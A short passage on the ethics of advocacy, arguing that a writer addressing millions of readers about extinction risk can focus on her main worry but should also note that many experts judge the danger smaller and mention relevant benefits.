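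Advocates could give more balance when their audience is less likely to hear the other side elsewhere. A speaker at a debate can leave the other side to her opponent, but someone writing a post for millions of strangers should assume that many of them will read nothing else on the subject that week. She can still spend nearly all of the post on extinction, if that worries her most. But she should also say that many experts think the danger is much smaller, and mention any benefit that would change what a reasonable reader decided to do.
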